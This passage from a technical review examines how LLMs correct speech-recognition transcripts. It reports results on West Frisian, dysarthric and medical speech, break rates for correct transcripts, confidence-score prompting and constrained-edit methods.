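GPT-5.1 removed 34% of the errors in transcripts of public sentences and 35% in transcripts of unpublished ones. If it had mainly been recalling sentences from its training data, it should have removed a much smaller share of the errors in the unpublished ones. The test covers only 203 sentences and four voices, but it is good evidence that GPT-5.1 knows Frisian well enough to correct transcripts.

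In both tests, GPT-5.1 did better than always picking the best candidate would have, so it must have supplied correct words that the recogniser had not proposed. In one sentence, all five candidates split "ynformaasjejûn" (information evening) into two words, and GPT-5.1 joined them. It also introduced about one new error for every four or five it fixed.

Fine-tuned Qwen3 left 97.3% of the Common Voice sentences unchanged, so it could do little harm but also corrected little. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller open models are hard to adapt to such languages. GPT-5.1's success fits the results for WavLM, since the recogniser here also used CTC and left many misspellings to correct. Both tests used written Frisian sentences, so they do not show whether GPT-5.1 would preserve a speaker's non-standard forms.

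### Counting the damage

WER combines repairs and damage in a single number. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, separate them:

fall in WER = (repaired words − damaged words + insertions removed) / words in the correct transcript

In a 1,000-word transcript, a corrector that repairs 30 words, damages 20 and removes 5 insertions lowers WER by 1.5 percentage points, the same as one that repairs 15 words and damages none. A doctor who has to check the result would much prefer the second corrector.

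They also report a break rate:

break rate = error-free transcripts that the corrector makes wrong / all error-free transcripts

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own transcripts and those of a separate recogniser, with and without the audio. The table shows break rates:

| Recordings | Own transcript, text only | Own transcript, with audio | Other recogniser, text only | Other recogniser, with audio |
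|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech on science | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

When Gemini corrected its own medical transcripts from text alone, the overall word error rate fell by 0.9 points, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. But Gemini also introduced errors into about one in eight of the transcripts that had been error-free. In one of them, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

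Some of this damage is only a matter of spelling, so someone has to read a sample of the broken transcripts. Repairs can be just as trivial, such as joining "post operative" into "postoperative" to match the reference. The formula also misses cases where the corrector swaps one wrong word for another. A recogniser wrote "oxyconosol" for "oxiconazole", an antifungal, and Gemini replaced that with "oxycontin", an opioid. This affects neither WER nor the count of damaged words, but a reader would have noticed the nonsense word and might not notice that the real drug name is wrong. For medical use, it would make sense to list every drug name the corrector introduces.

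Counts of the damage a corrector does depend, like WER, on the reference transcript. If annotators have already changed "I be" to "I'll be" in the reference, a corrector that makes the same change is credited with a repair. Some correctors are meant to tidy speech. *Mind the Pause* (Kumar, Gain and Ekbal, 2026) trained LLMs to remove fillers, repetitions and false starts from Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, which suits a chatbot but would invalidate a reading test.

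### Using the recogniser's confidence

One way to prevent damage is to tell the LLM which words the recogniser was unsure of. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, calculated a score for each word from the probabilities that the recogniser gave to different tokens. In its simplest form,

confidence = 1 − entropy / maximum possible entropy

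Entropy measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probability across possible tokens. The confidence score derived from it is 1 if one token gets all the probability and 0 if every token gets an equal share. The prompt shows the score after each word, as in "how[1.00] many[0.85] rafelles[0.61]", which the LLM should correct to "how many refills".

The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 130,000 pairs of transcripts from people with Parkinson's disease. They tested it on other people from the same collection and on TORGO, a separate collection of dysarthric speech. The table shows word error rates:

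| Test speech | No correction | Every transcript corrected | Corrected only if a word scores low | Scores in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, sentences that many participants read | 15.6% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Parkinson's, individual commands and free speech | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| TORGO | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.7% | 10.6% |

The large gains in the first row probably come from sentences the LLM had already seen in training. On TORGO, the same LLM nearly doubled the error rate when the prompt didn't include confidence scores. It changed "teased" to "asked" in "cub bear teased his papa", and forms of "ask" were 61 times as common as forms of "tease" in its training data. The recogniser transcribed "what apple trading at" as "what apple trained at", and the LLM corrected "trained" but also changed "what" to "what's". When the prompt included the scores, the LLM kept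 "teased" and "what" and still corrected "trained".

Confidence scores prevented nearly all the damage on TORGO, but the corrected transcripts were barely more accurate than the uncorrected ones. The scores mainly made the LLM intervene less often. When its edits changed an utterance's accuracy, they helped about twice as often as they harmed, whether confidence was high or low.

The method also needs tuning. Correction changed the WER of Whisper's transcripts of TORGO from 8.6% to between 8.5% and 15.4%, depending on the settings for the score. And the method requires probabilities that many commercial services do not provide.

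A recogniser's confidence in a word depends partly on how likely it expected that word to be, so its scores may also be misleading for speakers who use unusual words. It may give a fairly high score to a wrong but common word like "alias", and a low score to a dialect form that it transcribed correctly. The LLM would then use these scores to look for errors in the wrong places. Hernandez and colleagues did not test dialect or specialist speech, so it is unclear how often this happens.

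### Restricting edits and adding evidence

A stricter limit is to let the LLM only choose among the recogniser's candidates. Ma and colleagues describe a version that weighs both models:

choose the y in Z that maximises (1 − λ) log P(y|audio) + λ log P(y|Z)

The first probability comes from the recogniser and the second from the corrector. Alternatively, the LLM can write freely, and the system then uses the candidate closest to what it wrote. Both methods prevent the LLM from inventing a sentence, but they also prevent it from supplying a word that no candidate contains. In the West Frisian test, GPT-5.1 had an error rate of 12.1% on Common Voice when it had to choose a candidate, against 8.9% when it could rewrite the transcript.

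Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, found that an LLM corrected transcripts best when it could both choose among candidate transcripts and edit them. They started from a Whisper model already fine-tuned on dysarthric speech, with a WER of 13.6%. An LLM trained only to choose among five candidates lowered this to 13.3%, as did one trained only to edit the best candidate. An LLM that could do both lowered it to 11.8%, and introduced a WER of only 0.3% on transcripts that had been error-free. So correction can help a fine-tuned Whisper, at least with about 31,000 training examples of the same kind of speech. A corrector trained on standard speech raised the overall WER to 17.0%.

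A second recogniser's transcript can supply information that the first one lost. In *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, GPT-4o-mini rewrote Whisper's transcripts of Dutch children reading aloud. The rewritten transcripts revealed only 32% of the children's reading mistakes, down from 65%, and WER rose from 8.1% to 9.1%. The researchers then gave the LLM word-by-word comparisons of the story with Whisper's transcript and with a more literal one from a CTC recogniser. WER fell to 5.1%, and the transcripts revealed 70% of the mistakes. This method needs two recognisers and a known text, so it suits reading tests better than conversation.

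Giving the LLM the audio makes it more like the LLM decoders that some recognisers already use. With the audio, Gemini changed another recogniser's "see you soon" to "seizure", a correction no one could have safely inferred from the text. But it also left the drug name "forxiga" misspelt as "forxa", an error it had corrected when given only the text. The prompts also differed, so the audio may not fully explain the lower break rates. Audio does not prevent harmful edits in every model. GPT Audio raised WER by more than 8 points on two of the three collections, and Voxtral, an open model that seldom edits, showed no consistent fall in damage.

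The remaining option is to ask the speaker. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes a system that finds a doubtful stretch of speech, asks the person to repeat it, and lets an LLM change only those words. It reduced errors by up to 24% on recordings of meetings and dinner parties, but it has to interrupt people. The system learns to ask only where cleaner audio would change the recogniser's output. This helps when noise has obscured a word, but a surgeon whose clearly spoken "ileus" keeps being transcribed as "alias" would gain nothing from repeating it.
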